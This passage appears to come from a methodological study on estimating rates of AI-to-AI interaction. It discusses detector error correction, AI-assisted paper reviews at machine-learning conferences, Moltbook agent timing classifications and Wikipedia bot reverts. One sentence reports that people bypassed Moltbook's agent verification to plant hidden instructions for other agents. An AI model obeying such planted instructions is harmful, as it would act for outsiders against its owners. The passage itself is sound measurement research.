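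How well this shortcut works depends on the value of s. If s were 0.50 or less, the detector might never flag both parties, so the confirmed pairs would set no upper limit. The researcher would then have to sample the other groups, even though that is inefficient.

### Combining labels with detector output

Prediction-powered inference uses the detector's output for every interaction and a labelled sample to remove its bias. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, give the formula for an average:

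estimate = average prediction on unlabelled data + average of (true label − prediction) on labelled data

For pairs, the prediction can be 1 if the detector flags both parties and 0 otherwise. In the running example, the first term is 0.004489 and the second averages −0.004089 in a random labelled sample, so their sum is 0.0004. This method requires no assumptions about the detector's errors, because the labelled sample measures their combined effect.

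The result can still be less precise than an estimate that ignores the detector. Song and colleagues show that, when labels are a small fraction of the data, the method reduces the variance only if

variance of predictions < 2 × covariance of predictions and true labels.

The running example fails this test, since the left side is 0.0045 and the right side is 0.0006. Using the detector multiplies the variance by more than ten, because false pairs far outnumber real ones and the estimate shifts with how many false pairs happen to be in the labelled sample.

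A tuned version called PPI++ multiplies the predictions by a weight, λ, chosen to minimise the variance. Here the best λ is about 0.07, which reduces the variance by only 6% compared with using the labels alone. With the much better detector considered earlier (s = 0.97, f = 0.0001), the reduction would be about 93%. A weak detector is far more useful for choosing which interactions to label. In the audit above, using the same flags to divide the sample equally among the three groups cut the variance by about 90%.

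Design-based supervised learning allows for unequal sampling of this kind. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, replace each label with

corrected label = prediction + (R/π) × (true label − prediction)

where R is 1 if the researcher has labelled the item and 0 if not, and π is the probability of choosing it for labelling. The prediction comes from a model that the researcher trains on other labelled items. The corrected labels average to the right answer even if the predictions are poor, provided that π is known and never zero. If every prediction is zero, the method reproduces the audit: π is 0.4% for interactions with one flag, so each AI–AI pair found there counts 250 times.

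Researchers can also use the corrected labels in a regression, for example to test whether AI–AI contact is rising or is more common in some forums. Uncorrected labels are risky here. In one simulation by Egami and colleagues, 95% confidence intervals based on uncorrected labels that were 90% accurate contained the true value only 40% of the time. They also tested the correction method on 17 collections of text that a language model had labelled. In a collection about misinformation, the model was 78% accurate, and its estimates of each category's share were off by nine percentage points on average. With 100 expert labels, the corrected estimates had almost no bias, and their confidence intervals contained the true value 96% of the time.

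Both methods fail if the chance of being labelled depends on the true value in a way the researcher can't allow for. Song and colleagues made expensive houses in a dataset more likely to be labelled, and every method they tried gave biased results, including the one that used only the labels. A study of AI-to-AI interactions could have this problem if a platform deletes suspected bots before anyone can check them, or if annotators skip the exchanges they find hardest to judge.

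Training the detector on the same labelled sample used for the correction makes it appear more accurate on that sample than elsewhere, so the correction is too small. In Song and colleagues' tests, some intervals that should have contained the true value 90% of the time did so only about half the time. Using separate samples for training and correction prevents this, as does cross-fitting, in which each labelled item gets its prediction from a model trained on the others.

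### Extensions to pairs and networks

In recent work, Wang and colleagues extend these methods to U-statistics, which are averages over all possible pairs (or larger sets) of independent units, such as the average similarity between the writing of two randomly chosen accounts. The theory doesn't carry over directly to a platform's recorded interactions, because they are a small and far from random selection of its possible pairs.

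Their method also chooses units one at a time for labelling, and it weights each pair by the inverse of the product of its two units' selection probabilities. If each account has a 1% chance of being selected, a pair has a one in 10,000 chance, so each labelled pair gets a weight of 10,000. They reduce the resulting variance by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of pairs. For recorded interactions, it is simpler to sample the interactions themselves.

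*Dirichlet Meets Horvitz and Thompson* (2025) estimates homophily in a network of recorded links from a sampled part of it, weighting each observed link by the inverse of its chance of being in the sample. With 30% of accounts sampled, the bias was negligible in the initial experiments. But the method assumes that the sampled accounts' types are known, so it corrects for sampling and not for mislabelled accounts.

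Broska and Howes (2026) address dependence between interactions in *Cluster-Robust Prediction-Powered Inference*. They used face recognition to find politicians in television news, where images from the same cluster resemble each other. Standard prediction-powered intervals, meant to contain the truth 95% of the time, did so less than 60% of the time. Their corrected version can reach 95%, and it works even if only part of a cluster is labeled, but it assumes that different clusters are independent. Grouping interactions by their first party does not make the groups independent, because two groups may share the same second party.

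If the researcher wants only the AI–AI rate in the recorded interactions, and draws interactions independently at random, the uncertainty comes entirely from the draw. The usual sampling formulas then apply however similar the interactions are, although the researcher still needs exact confidence intervals when the sample contains few AI–AI pairs. Dependence between interactions matters when the researcher labels all the interactions of a few chosen accounts, or wants to generalise to other months or platforms.

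### Who can supply the true labels?

All of these methods assume that someone can find out whether a party is an AI. One could reasonably object that if a reader could tell from the text, a detector could too, and that the audit has only replaced one imperfect detector with another.

The objection is valid for audits that rely only on reading. Suppose that annotators never miss an AI but mistake 1% of people for one, independently at each end. A random audit of the running example would then find 888 AI–AI pairs per million interactions on average, more than twice the true number. Auditing only the interactions in which the detector flagged both parties would reduce the error, giving 342 pairs instead of the 324 that error-free annotators would find. But the figure of 342 assumes that the annotators' mistakes are unrelated to the detector's. If they mistook 30% of the people whom the detector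 had flagged for AIs, they would find about 1,070 pairs.

Reading the interactions can still help if a better source is available for some of the sample. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) uses three levels: automated labels for everything, ordinary human labels for a random sample, and expert decisions for a random part of that sample. The expert decisions correct the human labels, which correct the automated ones. When the human labels were informative, this reduced the typical error by 10–17% compared with using the expert decisions alone.

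Experts may concentrate on cases where the annotators disagree, but some cases where they agree must also have a chance of review, since two annotators can make the same mistake. The method also assumes that the expert's decision is correct. Chew and Williams point out that for subjective questions, the expert's decision defines the quantity being measured. But whether software wrote a message is a matter of fact, so the top level of review needs evidence from outside the text.

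The companies that run agents have some of the best evidence, because they could check sampled messages against their records and confirm which ones their agents sent. If the participating companies ran 60% of the AI endpoints, and their agents were no more likely than others to meet each other, they could confirm both parties in 36% of AI–AI interactions. A missing record would not show that a party was human, so the confirmed count is a lower bound unless every company takes part. Records that include the owner's instructions could also show whether an agent acted without prompting, which public data may never reveal.

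Platform logs can show whether a message came through a programming interface, and sometimes whether one operator controls several accounts. They are better evidence of automation than of authorship, since a person may schedule posts through software, and an agent using an ordinary browser can look like a person. But their errors have different causes from a text detector's, so the two are less likely to fail on the same messages.

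Agents that disclose what they are provide an easy source of known AI endpoints, but they may be easier to detect than agents that conceal it, which would make the estimate of s too high. A researcher who has the platform's permission can also seed it with agents and record everything they write. With 500 messages and s near 0.90, the standard error of s is 1.3 percentage points. If some of the seeded agents talk to each other, the researcher can directly measure how often the detector flags both, a rate needed to scale up the confirmed pairs in the audit.

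Seeded agents can't be used to estimate the false positive rate or how common other agents are. They should resemble the agents already on the platform, because the detector's sensitivity can vary greatly between models. The researcher must exclude the seeded agents' interactions from the final count.

The original study can sometimes collect the true types. Chao, Spiegelman and colleagues (2023), in *Estimation and inference for causal spillover effects in egocentric-network randomized trials*, did this for an HIV prevention trial in which trained participants passed advice to people in their networks. The recorded networks were partly wrong, so a validation study compared them with the true ones for some participants. Under their assumptions, if 20% of network members are not in the network recorded for them, the measured difference in risk is 20% too small. A study of a forum could similarly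 ask a random sample of members, during the study, to verify whether they are human or AI.

An outage at a model provider is a natural experiment, because agents that depend on the provider should stop interacting while most people carry on. Outages are more useful for identifying AI accounts than for counting AI–AI interactions. If every AI in the running example stopped, 39,600 interactions per million would disappear, but only 400 of them would be AI–AI. A 1% error in the expected volume of activity would be 10,000 interactions per million, or 25 times the AI–AI count.

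Identifying accounts this way also requires several outages or very active accounts. Someone who is silent in half of all one-hour periods has a 12.5% chance of being silent during three separate one-hour outages. People who write with a chatbot's help may stop posting too. When the whole platform goes down, as Moltbook did, everyone is silent, and the only evidence left is the order in which accounts return.

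### Several detectors and no true labels

Latent-class models are meant to work without true labels. The researcher runs several detectors on the same messages and assumes that each message belongs to one of two unobserved classes, AI or human. The researcher then estimates the class sizes and error rates that best explain how often the detectors agree.

Two detectors produce four combinations of labels, whose shares give three independent numbers. That is too few to estimate the five unknowns, which are the AI share and two error rates for each detector. Three detectors give seven numbers for seven unknowns. Two detectors are enough if the researcher has two groups of messages with different AI shares and the error rates are the same in both.

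The calculation assumes that the detectors' errors are independent once the true type is fixed. Suppose a forum has no AI systems, but 5% of its messages are in a formal style that each of three detectors flags 90% of the time. Each detector flags 1% of the other messages, and within each style their errors are independent. The calculation will give an AI-written share of 5%, with s = 0.90 and f = 0.01 for every detector. The fit is perfect because the messages do fall into two classes, but those classes are formal and informal, not AI and human. Adding more messages, or more detectors that react to the same style, would not reveal the mistake.

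How often this happens depends on the detectors. The seven detectors that Liang and colleagues ran on TOEFL essays shared many false positives, while the false positives of Open Pangram and Binoculars were nearly independent.

Counting pairs with a latent-class model also requires the detector's errors on the two parties to be independent or have a known correlation. If people who write formally mostly reply to each other, the model will misclassify them as a cluster of AI systems in conversation. Checking a few dozen of those accounts against operator records or platform logs could expose the error, so adding even a small set of true labels to the model is valuable.

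## Published counts re-examined

Peer review is a convenient setting for counting AI-to-AI interactions because every review belongs to a known paper. Sharma and colleagues ran one detector on papers from the machine-learning conferences NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, and on the reviews of those papers. An interaction is one paper paired with one of its reviews.

### Papers and reviews that both look AI-assisted

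In 16,575 pairs of a paper and its review from NeurIPS 2024, the detector flagged both texts 58 times, only the paper 65 times, only the review 3,432 times and neither 13,020 times. It flagged the paper in 0.7% of pairs and the review in 21%. If the two labels were unrelated, it would have flagged both texts in about 26 pairs (123 × 3,490/16,575), fewer than half the actual 58. The odds ratio is (58 × 13,020)/(65 × 3,432), or 3.4.

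| Conference | Both flagged | Paper only | Review only | Neither | Both, if unrelated | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2024 | 58 | 65 | 3,432 | 13,020 | 26 | 3.4 |
| NeurIPS 2025 | 111 | 264 | 3,686 | 18,135 | 64 | 2.1 |
| ICML 2025 | 110 | 182 | 2,341 | 10,430 | 55 | 2.7 |
| ICLR 2024 | 168 | 575 | 4,159 | 22,957 | 115 | 1.6 |
| ICLR 2025 | 517 | 965 | 11,900 | 33,173 | 395 | 1.5 |

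The paper does not report the last two columns, which are calculated from its counts. For ICML and ICLR, the three columns before them are also calculated, by subtracting the appendix's figures from one another. The appendix describes 743 "papers" at ICLR 2024 as AI-assisted, but the percentage it gives (2.7%) shows that these are pairs.

Chance is unlikely to explain the excess. If the pairs were independent, a 95% interval for the NeurIPS 2024 odds ratio would run from 2.4 to 4.8. But each paper has about four reviews, so the 123 pairs with a flagged paper come from only about 31 papers. Even if four reviews of a paper carried no more information than one, the interval would run from 1.7 to 6.9, which still excludes 1.

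The differences between conferences are harder to interpret because ICLR publishes all submissions, while the NeurIPS and ICML data consist mostly of accepted papers. Among accepted ICLR papers, the odds ratio is 2.4 for 2024 and 1.6 for 2025, so part of the gap may come from which papers are public.

An earlier section showed that independent errors cannot create an excess, so the excess must come from a real association or from errors that the two texts share. A real association could easily arise without anyone intending it. Sharma and colleagues expect AI use to vary between research areas, and conferences assign reviewers by expertise, so authors who use AI would tend to get reviewers who use it too.

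Paper quality is a less likely cause. The detector flagged more of the weaker papers, and reviewers might use chatbots more often for those papers. But at ICLR it flagged a slightly higher share of reviews for accepted papers than for rejected ones (16.6% against 15.0% in 2024, and 27.5% against 26.3% in 2025).

The detector could plausibly make the same error on a paper and its review. It models a text as a mixture, (1 − α)·P + α·Q, where P and Q are the word frequencies of human and AI writing, and flags the text if the best-fitting α exceeds 0.15. A review reuses many of the paper's words, so a subject whose ordinary vocabulary resembles AI writing could raise α in both. A paper about language models may also include their output, which reviewers may then quote. The detector's word frequencies come from abstracts in two areas of computer science and from AI paraphrases of them, so neither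 full papers nor reviews closely match the text used to build it.

### Correcting the NeurIPS count

Sharma and colleagues do not give a sensitivity or false positive rate for single papers or reviews. A detector that does better than chance cannot have a false positive rate f above the share of texts it flags, so at NeurIPS 2024 f is at most 0.7% for papers and 21% for reviews. Many of the flagged reviews must also have been flagged correctly, since a fixed false positive rate could not explain why the flagged share at ICLR rose from 15.5% to 26.7% in a year.

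The next table applies the correction for two detectors to NeurIPS 2024, assuming independent errors and a sensitivity of 0.80 at both ends.

| f for papers | f for reviews | AI–AI pairs | AI share of reviews, AI papers | AI share of reviews, all papers | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 91 | 59% | 26% | 4.1 |
| 0 | 10% | 82 | 53% | 16% | 6.2 |
| 0 | 15% | 76 | 49% | 9% | 10 |
| 0.2% | 0 | 80 | 71% | 26% | 7.0 |
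| 0.2% | 10% | 75 | 67% | 16% | 11 |
| 0.2% | 15% | 72 | 64% | 9% | 18 |
| 0.4% | 10% | 69 | 97% | 16% | 159 |

The corrected count varies little, from 69 to 91 pairs, and depends more on sensitivity than on the false positive rates. With s = 0.60 at both ends, the count in the second row would be 152 pairs instead of 82. Sensitivity may well be lower than 0.80 for some models, because the AI reference text came only from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o.

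The odds ratio varies far more, and every correction raises it. In the last row, nearly all reviews of AI-assisted papers are AI-assisted, which is hard to believe. If f for papers were above 0.5%, the corrected number of AI–AI pairs would exceed the number of pairs with an AI-assisted paper, which is impossible, whatever the error rates for reviews. So under independence, at least a third of the flagged papers must actually be AI-assisted.

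If the detector's errors on papers and reviews are not independent, the excess could be entirely false. Suppose f is 0.5% for papers and 10% for reviews, and AI-assisted papers and reviews meet at random. A correlation of about 0.11 between errors on human papers and human reviews would then produce all 58 double flags, although only about eight pairs would really be AI–AI. This is a demanding condition, because the detector would have to flag 56% of the human reviews of wrongly flagged papers, compared with 10% of human reviews in general. At ICLR 2025, where the excess is relatively smaller, that share would only have to be 27% if f for papers were 2%.

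Running the detector on ICLR papers and reviews from before ChatGPT would help decide between these explanations, because any odds ratio above 1 would come from shared errors. With the error rates just assumed, 10,000 of these paper-review pairs would include about five with both texts flagged if errors were independent, and 28 if errors were correlated strongly enough to explain the NeurIPS excess. Comparing pairs only within a research area would be less informative, because papers and reviews in the same area can share both habits of AI use and vocabulary.

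Later editions may contain a real excess of AI-to-AI interactions because of how organisers match authors with reviewers. ICML 2026 requires both groups to declare whether they accept conservative or permissive AI use and matches them accordingly.

Sharma and colleagues mainly wanted to learn whether AI-assisted reviews favour AI-assisted papers. These reviews initially appeared to raise ratings on ICLR's ten-point scale by 0.376 points more for AI-assisted papers than for others, but the difference shrank to 0.096 points (p = 0.058) when the researchers compared reviews of the same paper. They concluded that AI-assisted reviews are lenient towards weak papers in general, and that AI-assisted papers are over-represented among weak papers.

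### Moltbook agents that act on their own

Li asked which agents on Moltbook, the forum for AI agents, act without a person prompting them. The software that runs most of the agents wakes them on a schedule, whereas a person can prompt an agent at any time, so Li measured how regularly each account posted. He used the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the intervals between an account's posts divided by their mean. He classed accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were classed as autonomous, 54.8% were classed as human-influenced and 29.9% fell in between.

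Li gives no rate for interactions between two autonomous agents. Under random mixing, that rate would be 0.153², or about 2%, if none of the unclear accounts are autonomous, and 0.452², or about 20%, if all of them are. Both figures also assume that the classified accounts are representative of all accounts, although 82% of accounts had too few posts to classify.

These figures are also based on accounts instead of interaction endpoints. Autonomous agents posted about twice as often as human-influenced ones, with medians of 11.3 and 5.0 posts a day. If none of the unclear agents are autonomous and they post as often as the human-influenced ones, weighting by these medians raises the autonomous share from 15% to 29% and the share of pairs in which both agents are autonomous from 2% to 8%.

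The classification may miss many autonomous agents. *Autoreflection* (2026), a study of Moltbook agents that write about their own workings, accepts Li's point that a regular rhythm is good evidence of automation but denies that an irregular one proves a person was involved. An autonomous agent may post irregularly because it responds to mentions, retries after hitting a rate limit, checks the forum on schedule but decides not to post, or stops when its owner closes a laptop.

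The cut-off can fail when an agent doesn't post every time it wakes. If an agent wakes at perfectly regular intervals and posts with probability p each time, its coefficient of variation is √(1 − p), which is below 0.5 only if the agent posts on more than three quarters of its visits. An agent that posts on one visit in ten would score 0.95 and join the unclear group, even if nobody ever prompted it.

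The platform's outage could have pushed regular agents into the human-influenced group. A security breach took Moltbook offline from 31 January to 3 February 2026. If an agent posted exactly every four hours for three days before the outage and seven days after it, that single gap would give the agent a coefficient of variation of about 1.1 if the outage lasted 44 hours, as Li states, or 1.6 if it lasted 68 hours, as the start and end times in the same paper imply. As Li describes it, the calculation excludes intervals shorter than one second but does not adjust for the outage.

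Li's results for shorter periods are consistent with this problem. He classed 47.9% of active accounts as autonomous in the four days after the restart and 39.3% in the next four. Neither period contains the outage. Li attributes part of the lower overall figure to agents whose irregularity shows only over a longer time, which may also be true. Squaring the shares for the two periods gives 23% and 15%. Just before the shutdown, the autonomous share was 9.2%, and its square is less than 1%.

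Other data also cast doubt on the link between irregular timing and human prompting. *Form Without Function* found coefficients of at least 0.7 for 99 of the 100 most active agents still posting at the end of its 40 days of data. Most of these agents were plainly automated. The busiest performed 58,995 actions with a median interval of 0.012 seconds, in bursts separated by idle periods. These figures do not test Li's exact method, since they include comments, which he excluded because agents often write them in reaction to others.

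*Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) applied Li's upper cut-off to 10,659 agents whose owners it had identified and classed 20.1% of them as likely to be under human control. This is much lower than Li's 54.8%, at least partly because half of these agents had posted no more than twice, which is too few times to have a coefficient. Among the rest, the share must be at least 40%.

A second classifier in the same study, based on signs such as long inactive periods and little posting at night, picked out only 8.8%. The study treats posting around the clock as a sign of autonomy and found that agents' posts were spread almost evenly over the day. Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Agents in the Wild*, found peaks during North American and European business hours and inferred that people run most agents interactively. The two patterns are compatible, since 27% of posts in the first study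 appeared between midnight and 8 a.m. US Eastern time, compared with the 33% expected from an even spread. Neither pattern shows who prompted a given agent.

Agents with a known schedule would provide a better test. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) ran its own agents on Moltbook, normally waking them every 20 minutes, for about 400 sessions each in a week. Some sessions were restarted by hand, so even these agents would not look perfectly regular. The share that Li's cut-off classed as autonomous would directly estimate the cut-off's sensitivity for such agents. Estimating the false positive rate would also require accounts that people are known to have prompted.

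### The outage as a check on the classification

Li has no accounts with known labels and relies mainly on the outage to validate the method. Moltbook reset every agent's login token before it restarted, so owners had to reconnect their agents. Among accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li takes this as confirmation that the classification separates human-operated agents from autonomous ones.

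The comparison may be partly circular. If an account posted both before the outage and soon after it, the long gap in its record raises its coefficient, while accounts that joined later have no such gap. The first accounts to return could therefore look irregular because they returned, even if they had kept a perfect schedule at all other times.

The prediction is also unclear. Every agent needed its owner to reconnect it, so an early return is evidence of an attentive owner, whether or not that owner dictates posts. Li's account is also inconsistent. One passage reports that human-influenced agents came back first, while another attributes the high autonomous share after the restart to the early return of scheduled agents that needed no manual work. If either order of return counts as support, the outage cannot validate the method.

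### Four busy accounts and many missing names

Four accounts wrote about a third of Moltbook's comments, so measured interaction rates can depend heavily on how a few accounts are labelled. Nearly all of the four accounts' comments with a readable date appeared on 5 February. Where two or more of them commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Li concludes that one person controlled all four through a script. He also notes that their comments were more varied than those of typical accounts, which could mean there were several operators.

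Suppose that autonomous agents write 15.3% of the other commenters' comments and 15.3% of the posts receiving comments, and that comments are matched to posts at random. Then the share of comments written by autonomous agents on autonomous agents' posts is 1.6% if the four accounts are human-directed and 6.5% if they are autonomous. Either label is defensible, depending on what "AI" means, because the accounts were clearly automated but a person apparently directed the campaign.

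Another 174,282 comments, 39% of the dataset, have no named author. Leaving them out raises the four accounts' share of the remaining comments to nearly half. If they are kept as unknowns, and 2.4% of comments with a named author are autonomous–autonomous, the share for all comments is between 1.5% (if none of the unnamed authors are autonomous) and 7.4% (if all of them are). The dataset also contains only 11.6% of the comments posted in the period, and for the later days Li collected mainly comments on busy posts.

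These gaps affect network measures too. Li reports that "autonomous agents" have a reciprocity of 1.09%, about 23 times lower than in human social networks. But he calculated it from all 68,207 links between accounts, including those involving human-influenced or unclassified accounts. Only 1,510 of the 55,932 accounts were classed as autonomous. If links fell on accounts at random, about 50 would join two autonomous accounts, too few to measure a reciprocity near 1%. The actual number of such links is probably higher because classified accounts are more active.

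Missing comments also lower measured reciprocity. If half of all links are lost at random, the measured figure halves. Other studies of Moltbook found higher values, with 3.3% in *Form Without Function*, 4.1% in Zhang and colleagues' data and 19.7% in Holtz's. The studies cover different dates and captured different shares of the comments, and Li counted only comments on posts, not replies to other comments. Because the results differ 18-fold on a single platform, any one of them is a weak basis for comparing AI systems with people.

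### Treating every account as an AI

Many studies of Moltbook avoid the classification problem by treating all accounts as AI agents. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) built a network from comments and replies on this assumption in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities*, and Zhang and colleagues and *Form Without Function* did the same. These studies therefore assume an AI–AI rate of 100%, compared with 2% to 20% if both parties must be autonomous in Li's sense.

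The assumption is reasonable if "AI" means an account that the platform registered as an agent, but less safe if it means that an AI wrote the messages. Zhang and colleagues state that people cannot post on Moltbook directly, but Li cites an investigation by the news site 404 Media which found that an exposed database let anyone post as any agent. According to *When Agents Talk* (2026), people also bypassed the platform's agent verification to run large spam campaigns and to plant hidden instructions for other agents.

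Cha and Kim (2026), in *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community*, are more cautious. They studied 202,213 posts from April and May 2026 and say they cannot verify that every account is non-human. They treat very high output, such as one account posting every 3.4 minutes for 15 days, as evidence of automation, but they do not classify accounts. Their claims are about the text that accounts produced, and most do not depend on the AI–AI rate.

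Even if every account is an agent, the number of separate parties is uncertain. Zhang and colleagues found signs of coordination, such as shared naming patterns or duplicate content, in 13.7% of agents. In the largest operation, 136 accounts posted the same cryptocurrency message 2,411 times. Agents answering themselves made up 8% of replies.

### Registered bots on Wikipedia

Wikipedia has much better labels. Its bots do routine editing, such as correcting spelling or undoing vandalism, and each needs official approval and its own registered account. *Even good bots fight*, published in 2017, used these registrations to study how often bots reverted (undid) each other's edits between 2001 and 2010. Registration makes false positives very rare. The main remaining error is missing unapproved bots, which can only lower the count of bot–bot reverts.

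The dispute over this study was about what the interactions meant. The study treated reverts between bots as disagreements and concluded that even well-meaning bots can end up in continuing conflict. Geiger and Halfaker (2017) repeated and extended the analysis in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*. They examined the reverts in context and sorted them into types using the notes that accompany edits. They found that most were routine and often cooperative work.

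Their leading example is Addbot, which in March 2013 reverted 146,614 contributions by other bots in 20 days. For years, dozens of bots had maintained links between versions of the same article in different languages. Wikipedia then moved these links to a central database, Wikidata, and Addbot removed the old copies. Its operator had described the task in advance and obtained approval from the communities concerned. Addbot's edits came after the period the original study covered, but the study's method would have counted them all as conflict.

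Geiger and Halfaker note that editors and earlier researchers usually look for repeated reverts in both directions as a sign of an edit war, since a single revert may be an ordinary correction. Finding such sequences requires knowing the order and content of the edits as well as who made them. Even then, the same pattern can have different causes. Two operators may disagree about whether a task is worth doing, or only about how to do it.
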